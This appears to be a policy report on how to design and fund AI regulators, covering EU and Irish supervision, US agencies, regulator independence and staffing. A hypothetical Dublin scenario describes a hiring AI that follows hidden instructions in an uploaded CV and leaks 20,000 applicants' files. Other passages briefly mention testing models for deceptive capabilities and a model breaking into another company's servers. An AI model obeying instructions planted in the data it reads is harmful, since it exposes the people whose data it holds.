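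Data protection authorities have a strong claim to supervise AI in hiring, credit and policing, where the main question is whether a system treats people fairly and uses their data lawfully. Their claim is weak for an AI-controlled factory press, which can crush a worker's hand without processing any personal data. They would also have to divide their staff between AI supervision and GDPR complaints.

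| Body | Kind | Field | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | Regulator | General-purpose models and certain AI systems | Inspections, orders and fines |
| AI Office of Ireland | Coordinator, closest to a technical institute | Whole AI Act in Ireland | Arranges cooperation and expertise |
| Workplace Relations Commission (Ireland) | Regulator | AI at work | Orders, and fines after court confirmation |
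| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Regulator | Personal data; AI in policing, borders and justice | Orders and fines |
| Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | Regulator | AI with no more specific authority | Inspections, orders and fines |
| BaFin (Germany) | Regulator | AI in regulated financial services | Inspections, orders and fines |
| ACN (Italy) | Regulator and operational agency | Most AI systems; cybersecurity | Orders and fines; incident response |

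The national authorities' powers are only months old, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so it is too early to compare results. Judged by design alone, Germany's default rule and complaints office are worth copying, with the addition of a named body that must settle disputes between authorities by a fixed date.

### What moved to Brussels

The original AI Act divided the work between Brussels and national authorities by separating models from systems. A model is the underlying engine, and a system is the product people use. This is awkward when one company makes both, because Brussels would examine the model while national authorities in up to 27 countries examined the system.

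The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for two groups of AI systems since 2 August. The first covers systems built by the same company or corporate group that developed their underlying general-purpose model. The second covers systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which EU law defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

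The legislators changed the Commission's November 2025 proposal, so summaries of that proposal can be misleading here. They extended the first group to companies within the same corporate group, so a developer can't avoid the AI Office by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. The Commission had proposed one exception, for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, and the legislators added others. National authorities now also keep responsibility for first-group systems used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

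OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises it. If a Dublin start-up builds its hiring program on one of those models, Irish authorities supervise the start-up. The AI Office supervises an assistant inside Facebook, whoever developed the underlying model. Irish authorities also supervise an Irish employer that uses any of these products, unless the employer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. A dispute over one hiring decision could therefore involve both the AI Office, which supervises the product, and Irish authorities, which supervise its use.

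The change makes sense for products that a few companies sell in the same form across Europe. One team can study a product once, and its maker can't look for the most lenient country. The change also spares Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, from supervising those companies on behalf of other European countries.

The drawback is that a national authority can no longer act under the AI Act against the provider of such a system, even if the harm is in its own country. It can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has four months to announce whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. That is a long wait when a product has millions of users. The AI Office may also have to turn cases down for lack of staff, since the Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" without giving a figure.

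National authorities keep their powers under other laws. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to stop ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data for about a month. The Omnibus still allows this, so some governments may turn to privacy law when they find EU enforcement too slow.

### The American approach

The United States has no federal AI regulator. Its nearest substitute is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which applies a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people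 at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

The FTC could do this without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law, and companies cannot ignore the FTC as they could ignore a request from CAISI. Anthropic said the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. This suggests that a general law can influence AI developers even before an agency reaches a decision.

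But the FTC has to fit every danger into consumer law. Advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist is a fairly ordinary case of deception. The case is harder if a developer's model breaks into another company's servers during a test, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it may at first only get an order, which it can punish the company for breaking later.

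California is one of two states that have given AI duties to offices with other main jobs. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office can't fine developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue them, for up to $1 million per violation.

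New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and here too the attorney general can go to court. Putting the office inside a regulator seems the better choice because its staff can learn from colleagues who examine large companies, though California's emergency office may organise help faster if an AI incident endangers the public.

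After one serious incident, a developer could therefore owe reports to California and New York on different timetables while answering an FTC subpoena. SB 53 partly addresses this because it lets California's emergency office allow developers to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, but Congress has not yet created one.

### One incident in Dublin

Suppose it is January 2028. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems apply, and Ireland has completed its NIS2 law. A Dublin company with 400 staff runs an online service that ranks job applicants. It built the service on an American developer's model. An attacker uploads a CV containing hidden instructions, and the service follows them and sends out the files of 20,000 other applicants, all in Ireland. Some files include health details. The company discovers the leak at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

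NIS2 covers the company because it provides a cloud service. The GDPR covers it because it decides how to use the applicants' data. The AI Act covers it because hiring systems are high-risk. Under the three laws as they stood in late 2026, it would have to tell the following:

| Who must be told | By when | Law |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre | Early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, fuller report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, final report within a month after that | NIS2 |
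| Data Protection Commission | 9 a.m. on Thursday | GDPR |
| The applicants, if the leak puts them at high risk | Without undue delay | GDPR |
| Workplace Relations Commission | As soon as the company establishes a likely link between the AI system and the harm, and within 15 days at most | AI Act |

The duty to report under the AI Act is the least certain. A leak counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to one of the harms listed in the Act, such as breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Here the program itself disclosed the files, so the company would be wise to report. If the attacker had stolen them from an ordinary database, the AI Act might not apply. If the company had built the service on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office in Brussels, which would pass the information back to Ireland.

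Three public bodies now want much the same facts from engineers who are still trying to stop the leak. A single reporting portal would remove some of the duplication. The company would fill in one form and update it as it learned more, and the portal would send each body the relevant parts. The Commission has proposed an EU portal, run by ENISA, for reports under the GDPR and NIS2. The proposal would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach. In July 2026 it still had to go through the EU's legislative process, separately from the AI Omnibus (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Ireland could build a national portal without waiting for the EU one and include AI incidents from the start.

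Duties to share information help when a company reports to one body and forgets another. NIS2 already requires cybersecurity authorities to tell the data protection authority about a likely breach of personal data. It also bars them from fining a company for conduct that the data protection authority has already fined. Under the AI Act, the Workplace Relations Commission would have to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the Data Protection Commission. There is a gap between cybersecurity and AI, because the AI Office of Ireland's job is to coordinate the country's 15 AI authorities, and the National Cyber Security Centre is not one of them. The AI Office and the Centre should sign an agreement in advance.

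A joint investigation would let the authorities examine the company's logs and interview its engineers only once. Under the Irish Act, the AI Office of Ireland is expected to support such work. Lawyers have to plan joint investigations carefully, because evidence gathered under one law may not be usable under another. The Omnibus, for instance, allows the Commission's AI Office to use what it collects from providers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Investigators should agree at the start which powers they are using and which authority will need each document.

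One body also has to lead the response. The National Cyber Security Centre should lead while files are still leaking, because stopping the attacker is more urgent than issuing fines. The Data Protection Commission could then take over, because the main harm is to the applicants' privacy. The lead body would set the timetable and give the company a single contact, but it could not make the other bodies' decisions. The Data Protection Commission would still have to judge whether the company protected the data properly, and the Workplace Relations Commission would have to judge whether the program was robust enough against manipulation.

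In Italy the same company would report to only two public bodies, the ACN and the data protection authority, because the ACN handles both cybersecurity and hiring systems. But the ACN may later fine the company it is offering to help.

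## Protecting the body from ministers and industry while keeping it accountable

Suppose the Dublin company that leaked 20,000 applicants' files is a large employer in a minister's constituency, and the minister rings the Data Protection Commission to suggest a small fine. The commissioners can refuse safely only if the minister cannot dismiss them, cut their budget or take away their investigators. Formal independence is legal protection against such reprisals. It does not guarantee independence in practice, because a well-protected official may still do what the minister wants.

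### What to look for in the law

The GDPR is a good standard for checking a public body's formal independence part by part because it covers nearly every part.

| Part | What to check | The GDPR's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the head, and how openly | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body, by a transparent procedure |
| Term | Its length, and whether the head can serve again | At least four years; national law decides on renewal |
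| Dismissal | The permitted grounds | Serious misconduct, or no longer meeting the conditions for the job |
| Instructions | Whether anyone may give them | Members may neither seek nor take instructions |
| Budget | Who controls the money once parliament has granted it | A separate, public annual budget |
| Staff | Who hires and manages them | The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members |
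| Publication | Whether the body needs permission | A public report every year, and opinions on its own initiative |

A gap in one protection can undo the others. A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator's head may still block the regulator's hiring. A head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, so a single term of six or seven years is safer than two terms of four. Freedom to publish matters most for a technical institute, which often has no other way to pressure a company or a minister.

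The AI Act requires less independence than the GDPR does. National authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act does not generally protect their heads from dismissal. The AI Office is even less independent of politics because it is part of the Commission, which politicians lead.

### Measuring independence

In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted an index of central bank independence to regulators. His index has 21 questions in five groups: the agency's head, the management board, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. Each answer scores between 0 (no independence) and 1 (full independence). Each group's score is the average of its answers, and the final score is the average of the five group scores.

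For example, a single minister might appoint an agency head (0) for a four-year term (0.4) that is renewable once (0.5). The minister can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67). The head may hold no other government office (1), and the law requires the head to be independent (1). These scores average about 0.60. If the minister could dismiss the head at will, the dismissal score would drop to 0 and the average to 0.48. The agency's final score would fall by just 0.02, because the head's scores make up only one of five groups.

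That is a small change for what may be the most important protection. The index is useful for comparing many agencies, but a designer should look at the weakest answer as well as the average. In 2012, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop addressed part of the problem by using a statistical model to estimate how well each legal provision indicates an agency's formal independence, instead of giving the groups equal weight.

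In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Hanretty and Koop then asked whether formal independence makes a difference in practice. They used turnover among agency heads as a sign of political interference, since a new government that controls an agency can push out its head. By this measure, agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent. However, the measure cannot detect a head who stays in office by avoiding conflict, and Martino Maggetti's 2007 comparison of Western European regulators found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

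A government that cannot give a regulator orders later has more reason to appoint allies at the start. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments at regulators in 16 Western European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed where the agency had more formal independence. Strong protection against dismissal should therefore come with an open competition for the post, published criteria and approval by more than the governing party.

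### Three judgments on data protection authorities

In three cases, the EU Court of Justice has turned these general points into rules. All three arose under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence".

*Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010) concerned German state governments' power to scrutinise the authorities that oversaw companies' use of personal data. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that government scrutiny kept them answerable to voters. The Court disagreed because a state government might want to protect an important local employer or obtain a company's data for tax or police work. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) notes that the Court required independence from government even where an authority supervises only the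 private sector.

The Court thought the risk of ministerial interference was enough, so the Commission did not have to show that any had occurred. Officials might adjust their decisions in advance to what the government would accept, which the Court called "prior compliance". A designer should therefore remove a minister's power to direct or overturn the body's decisions, even if no minister has ever used it.

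Austria lost *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10, 2012) even though it had banned instructions to the members of its data protection commission. The member who ran the commission's daily business was a Federal Chancellery official whose superior there could affect that official's career. The commission's office staff also belonged to the Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to information about every aspect of the commission's work. Because the commission had to supervise the Chancellery's own use of data, its staff were in effect inspecting their employer. After this case, a ban on instructions is not enough, and the body also needs its own staff and line of management. Ministers should not have an unlimited right to information about its work.

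*Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, 2014) concerned András Jóri, who became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the start of 2012, ending his term almost three years early, and appointed someone else as its head. The Court accepted that a country may redesign its authority but held that it must normally let the current head finish the term. Otherwise, any government could remove an inconvenient regulator by renaming the office. A law that replaces one body with another should therefore say what happens to the existing head. The safest option is to move the head to the new body for the rest of the term.

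The Hungarian judgment came less than six months before Jóri's term would have ended, and he did not return to office. A court can set a rule for future governments, but its judgment may come too late to help the official who exposed the problem.

### American law after Trump v. Slaughter

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court accepted an argument much like the one Germany had made unsuccessfully. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

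In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the restriction on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it. He argued that a president cannot fairly be blamed for the decisions of an official the president cannot remove. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court regards as executive work. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected FTC commissioners on the theory that their work was mainly legislative and judicial.

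The majority also doubted that independent agencies are really independent, because officials free of the president's control may become more dependent on Congress. This concern is serious, since Congress controls their budgets. But a legislature of several hundred members has more trouble steering a particular case than a president who can dismiss a commissioner immediately.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The day after the ruling, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

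The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court sided with a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes it more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

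The Court did not settle whether lower-ranking officials keep their protection. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was broad enough to threaten ordinary civil servants' protection, though other precedents still support that protection.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

FTC commissioners still have seven-year terms, but the president can dismiss them at any time. They could therefore lose their jobs for pursuing the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI too hard, or not hard enough. Verfassungsblog points out that the Court did not squarely decide whether the president can also give commissioners orders. Commissioners who fear dismissal may do what the president wants without being ordered to, which is the prior compliance that worried the EU court.

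The ruling also affects European data. The 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets companies send personal data to the United States partly because the FTC supervises how American companies handle it. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, raised the ruling with the European Commission in a letter of 31 July (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). She pointed out that the framework refers explicitly to the FTC's independence and to the old limits on dismissal, according to IAPP's *EDPB requests review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework following Trump v. Slaughter*.

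Verfassungsblog suggests that the president could restore some independence through an executive order, which would bind the administration until a president publicly repealed it. That would be a weak guarantee, because the president it restrains could repeal it. The framework remained in force in August, but the GDPR requires the Commission to review such a decision when circumstances change.

#### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

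The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. It has five seats, and its members come from both parties and serve six-year terms. It advises the president and Congress but cannot compel anyone. Trump dismissed two of its Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The dismissals and the chair's planned departure left a single Republican on the board. Without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act, the board could not open or close projects. The Record reported that its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

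A district court ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), mainly because the board's statute sets no limit on dismissal. Judges have sometimes inferred one for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises. The appeals court then paused the appeal to wait for *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). James was still urging the court to protect the board in November 2026, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

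*Slaughter* may leave some room for bodies of this kind, because the majority accepted that its rule need not cover an agency with no executive power. Congress could therefore try to protect an advisory board or a testing institute by writing an explicit limit on dismissal into the statute. The courts might still reject the limit, but the D.C. Circuit's order shows that a body has little chance of protection without one.

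For regulators, Congress has to use other tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests Senate approval of nominees, general rules of procedure, quorums, and supermajority votes. If the president's party has a bare majority on a commission, a supermajority vote would need support from at least one member of the other party. These rules can stop a president from using an agency, but they cannot make the agency act. A quorum requirement is particularly risky for a watchdog, because a president who dislikes its reports can silence it by dismissing enough members.

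### White House control of CAISSI

CAISSI had few protections because it has no statute of its own. In April 2026 its director left within days of being hired. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. In August, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

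The White House was meanwhile taking a larger role. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation came around the time of the director's dismissal, though nothing public connects the two events. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

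Much of this account rests on anonymous sources, but they come from both sides. A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. The Associated Press reports that others argue moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

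This argument has some merit. A test result is of little use if it reaches the president's staff after they have approved a model's release, and officials can easily overlook a small centre inside a large department. But the people who receive a finding first should not also decide whether anyone else sees it. If the centre reports that a model is safe, a foreign government or a hospital needs to know that the centre could have reported the opposite. The Associated Press reported that some critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry.

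A better arrangement would give the White House a liaison team from CAISSI and leave the testing and its director in the Commerce Department. The centre would have to publish its results by a fixed date, except for details that would help an attacker. The White House would then get the centre's advice early but could not withhold the results indefinitely.

### An AI regulator that the industry pays for

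A body kept at a distance from ministers still needs protection from the companies it oversees. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees American brokers and is funded by them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

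*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes how Hassabis's proposal would work. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same approach.

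The main arguments for such a body are that companies employ most of the people who know how to test these models, and that a private organisation could revise its tests faster than a federal agency can revise its rules. Hassabis would also make participation voluntary at first, which would let the testers learn before their mistakes could keep a product off the market.

The obvious danger is that the companies would be paying their own examiners. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this problem by having more public than industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

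They would therefore separate three jobs that Hassabis's body might combine. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, for example RAND on national security together with the Center for Democracy & Technology on civil rights.

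Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and access to their models, including models they use only internally, for several years in a single agreement. A company that disliked a result could not then quietly withdraw either. They want the body to decide, before its first classified finding, what it will publish, what it will tell only the developer and what it will keep secret. It should also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and admit that its early results are provisional.

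These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify who would provide the neutral funding. A public grant would bring back the risk of political pressure, while a charitable foundation might have its own views on AI. A compulsory levy on developers, at a rate set by law, would be better than voluntary contributions because no company could threaten to stop paying.

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) predicts that the state would gradually absorb such a body. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules and to enforce the law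 directly.

The courts have also pushed for closer public supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the D.C. Circuit concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Brokers can hardly do business without FINRA membership, so expulsion can close a firm. Frazier argues that a private body that can keep a company out of the market needs close public supervision, but that such supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

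Frazier would instead create several small private evaluators, each under an agency that knows the subject. An evaluator for cyber risks might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISSI would set the minimum tests for all of them. A federal agency would either decide whether to punish a company or block a model, or promptly review such decisions before they took effect.

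The last part of this plan is its strongest, and it fits Nguyen and colleagues' proposal. Private experts can run tests, but a public regulator should decide what happens to a company that fails them. Splitting testing by subject is less convincing. Nguyen and colleagues call skilled evaluators the scarcest resource, and several bodies would have to compete for them. A model that can break into a laboratory's computers and then interpret the pathogen data there would also need testers who understand both risks. Frazier acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator.

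Congress acted in 1975 because self-regulation had fallen short, so its absorption by the state is not necessarily a failure. But after *Slaughter*, the president can probably remove the SEC's commissioners at will. If so, a FINRA-style body for AI under a similar agency could end up depending on the industry for its money and on the president for its final decisions.

### Staff who move to and from companies

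A body that tests advanced AI has to hire from the companies it tests, and those companies will want to hire its staff back. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to test its model leniently. Nguyen and colleagues call for conflict-of-interest rules that would make evaluation a profession instead of a step toward a job at an AI company.

Existing law offers good models. American federal employees generally may not work on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. After leaving government, they may never represent anyone before it on a specific matter, such as an investigation, in which they were personally and substantially involved. EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving, and senior officials normally may not lobby former colleagues for the first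 12 months. The GDPR requires each country to set rules on what jobs and benefits members and staff of its data protection authority may accept during and after their term.

Shareholdings are probably the most urgent conflict of interest for an AI body. An engineer from a leading developer may own stock worth many times a public salary, so recruits should have to sell their shares in AI companies before they start. They should also take no part in decisions about their former employer for two years. If they begin serious talks about a new job, they should report them immediately so that the body can move them to other work the same day.

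Restrictions on where staff can work after leaving need more care, because few good engineers will apply if nobody may join a developer for three years. A total ban makes sense for the head and the few people who decide on fines or suspensions, and the state should pay them while it lasts. For a junior tester, a six-month delay and a lifelong duty of confidentiality may be enough. The body should publish how many of its staff leave for companies it oversees, since a steady flow to one developer would be a warning sign even if everyone had followed the rules.

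### Accountability without control

An independent regulator can still be lazy, unfair or wrong. In the German case, the EU court explained that an independent authority can be subject to some democratic influence. Parliament can define the authority's powers, take part in choosing its head and require it to report. Judges can review its decisions, but the government cannot decide its cases.

The first check on the regulator is a requirement to give reasons for its decisions, because the other checks depend on those reasons. Each decision should state the facts the regulator found, the duty the company breached and why a milder measure would not have worked. The company can then show a judge exactly where it thinks the decision is wrong, and the public can compare the decision with how the regulator treated a competitor.

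Court review protects companies against unlawful decisions, but a slow appeal can ruin a company that was right or leave a dangerous product on sale. Frazier proposes that Congress set deadlines for reviewing decisions to block a model, name one court to hear the appeals and decide in advance whether the developer may release the model with temporary safeguards during the appeal. These are good rules for any country. For the most severe risks, a blocked model should stay off the market until the court has ruled.

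Auditors and legislators should concentrate on the body's general performance. A national audit office can examine whether a regulator wasted money or let complaints pile up for years. The GDPR allows such financial control as long as it does not affect the regulator's independence. A parliamentary committee can question the head about a closed case or a change of policy. It should avoid pressing for a particular result in an open case, because legislators may want to protect large employers in their constituencies.

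Published reports give ministers much of the information the Austrian chancellor had demanded, but everyone else gets it at the same time. A yearly report should cover cases opened and closed, how long they took, how courts ruled on the body's decisions and what the body failed to do. If some findings have to stay secret for security reasons, a judge or a cross-party committee with security clearance should be able to check that those reasons are genuine.

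The minister who rang about the Dublin company can object properly by asking parliament to lower the maximum fine for future cases, or by sending the regulator a written submission that goes on the public file. The regulator should also keep a record of her call and publish it when the case closes. Most ministers would not make such a call if they knew the record would be published.

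## Setting the budget and hiring the staff

A minister who cannot interfere in a regulator's cases can still give it too little money to finish them. One protection is to publish a budget calculation that starts with the tasks in the regulator's mandate, so that anyone who proposes a cut has to say which work should stop.

### From workload to headcount

The following formula gives the number of staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working year:

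> staff = sum of (tasks × hours per task) ÷ productive hours per person × (1 + margin)

The tasks cover only the specialists' work. The margin adds the lawyers, managers and support staff whom the specialists need.

Staff have fewer productive hours than their contracts suggest. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers at least 25 days of leave, 8 public holidays, 5 days for training and 3 for volunteering. That leaves 219 of about 260 weekdays a year, or about 1,620 hours at 7.4 hours a day. Illness and internal meetings might take another hour a day, leaving about 1,400 hours.

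Suppose the AI Authority in the model clause expects the following work each year. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Task | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| Incident reports | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Complaints | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Investigations | 4 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| All tasks | | | 48,600 |

Dividing 48,600 by 1,400 gives about 35 FTE, and a 35% margin raises this to 47. Doubling the number of evaluations would raise the total to about 73 FTE, while doubling the number of complaints would add only about four FTE. A designer should therefore put most effort into estimating the number of evaluations, even though complaints are far more numerous.

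The figure of 900 hours may be too low for the most advanced models. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that then housed AISI, said in its annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 models, or about 12 a year since November 2023. If AISI's 100 or so technical staff did nothing but test, each model would take more than 11,000 hours. The real figure must be much lower, because the staff also do research and the team was smaller at first. But if they spent even a fifth of their time on testing, each model would take about 2,300 hours. At that rate, the Authority would need 87 FTE instead of 47.

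Annual totals also don't show peaks in workload. Sixty incident reports a year is little more than one a week, but ten could arrive together if many companies use the same faulty model. Those ten would take 600 hours, a full week's work for about 19 specialists. The Authority should decide in advance which evaluations it will pause when this happens.

AI tools may reduce some of these hours. In the latest Civil Service People Survey, 57% of DSIT staff said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Saving one hour a week would add about 3% to a person's productive time, or roughly one FTE in a team of 35. AI agents might save much more on routine test runs, but they also give the Authority more behaviour to test. The Authority should recalculate the hours every year.

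### What existing bodies have

The available figures for AI bodies measure different things. DSIT (2025) published a budget plan up to 2030 for the AI Security Institute (AISI), and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added to it a year later. The best guide to AISI's size is its job advertisement, *Director AISI*. For the EU's AI Office, Stan counted one unit, and McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion three days later.

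| Body | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | November 2026 | Budget |
| AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | October 2025 | Planned budget for 2025/26, then for each year to 2029/30 |
| AISI | £120 million | October 2026 | Additional investment |
| AISI | About 200 people | June 2026 | All staff, over 100 of them technical |
| AI Office | 36 people | July 2026 | Model evaluation unit only |
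| AI Office | 38 people | July 2026 | Additional staff to monitor AI companies |

CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The two do similar work, so the comparison is fair. The gap is striking because most of the leading AI developers are American, like CAISI.

The AI Security Institute's budget of £60 million a year comes to about £300,000 for each member of staff, roughly twice its highest advertised technical salary. The money left after salaries has to cover costs such as pensions, offices, equipment and research grants. The institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. A country without shared computers would have to buy or rent them, so a budget based only on headcount and salaries would be far too small.

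DSIT intended the £60 million a year to "maintain current operations". Because the sum is fixed, annual inflation of 2.5% would reduce its real value to about £56 million by 2029/30. The effect of the extra £120 million depends on how quickly AISI can spend it. Spread evenly over three years, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

The AI Office's 36 evaluators have about 50,400 productive hours a year. That is close to the workload in the example, but only if colleagues elsewhere in the Commission supply the lawyers and managers. The 38 additional staff may include some of the same people, so adding the two figures could count them twice. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the team to 160 by 2030. It predicts that a team of 36 will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking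 companies systematically. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time equivalent staff for its national authorities, depending on the bodies it already had. Even 25 would give Ireland's 15 authorities an average of fewer than two each. The estimate also predates the final text of the Act and countries' decisions about how to divide the work. A government should make its own estimate for each authority it names.

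### Where the money comes from

| Source | Stability | Independence | Incentive for the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Low, because legislators decide every year | Weak if the same politicians dislike its findings | Avoid angering legislators before the vote |
| Multi-year settlement | Fairly high, until a government changes its plans | Better, because ministers have fewer chances to apply pressure | Plan ahead and offer longer contracts |
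| Industry levy | High with many payers, low with few | Good if the law sets the rate | Find companies that have not paid |
| Fees for particular work | Varies with demand | Weak if companies can take their business elsewhere | Do more of the work that earns fees |
| Retained fines | Very low | Free of ministers, but dependent on winning cases | Prefer large, easy fines |

CAISI depends on annual appropriations. Its $10 million is about 0.012% of the $81 billion in regular funding in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The same bill pays for prisons, weather satellites and preparations for the 2030 census, so legislators have little time for a small testing centre. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually continues the previous year's funding, and agencies generally cannot start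 new programmes during that period.

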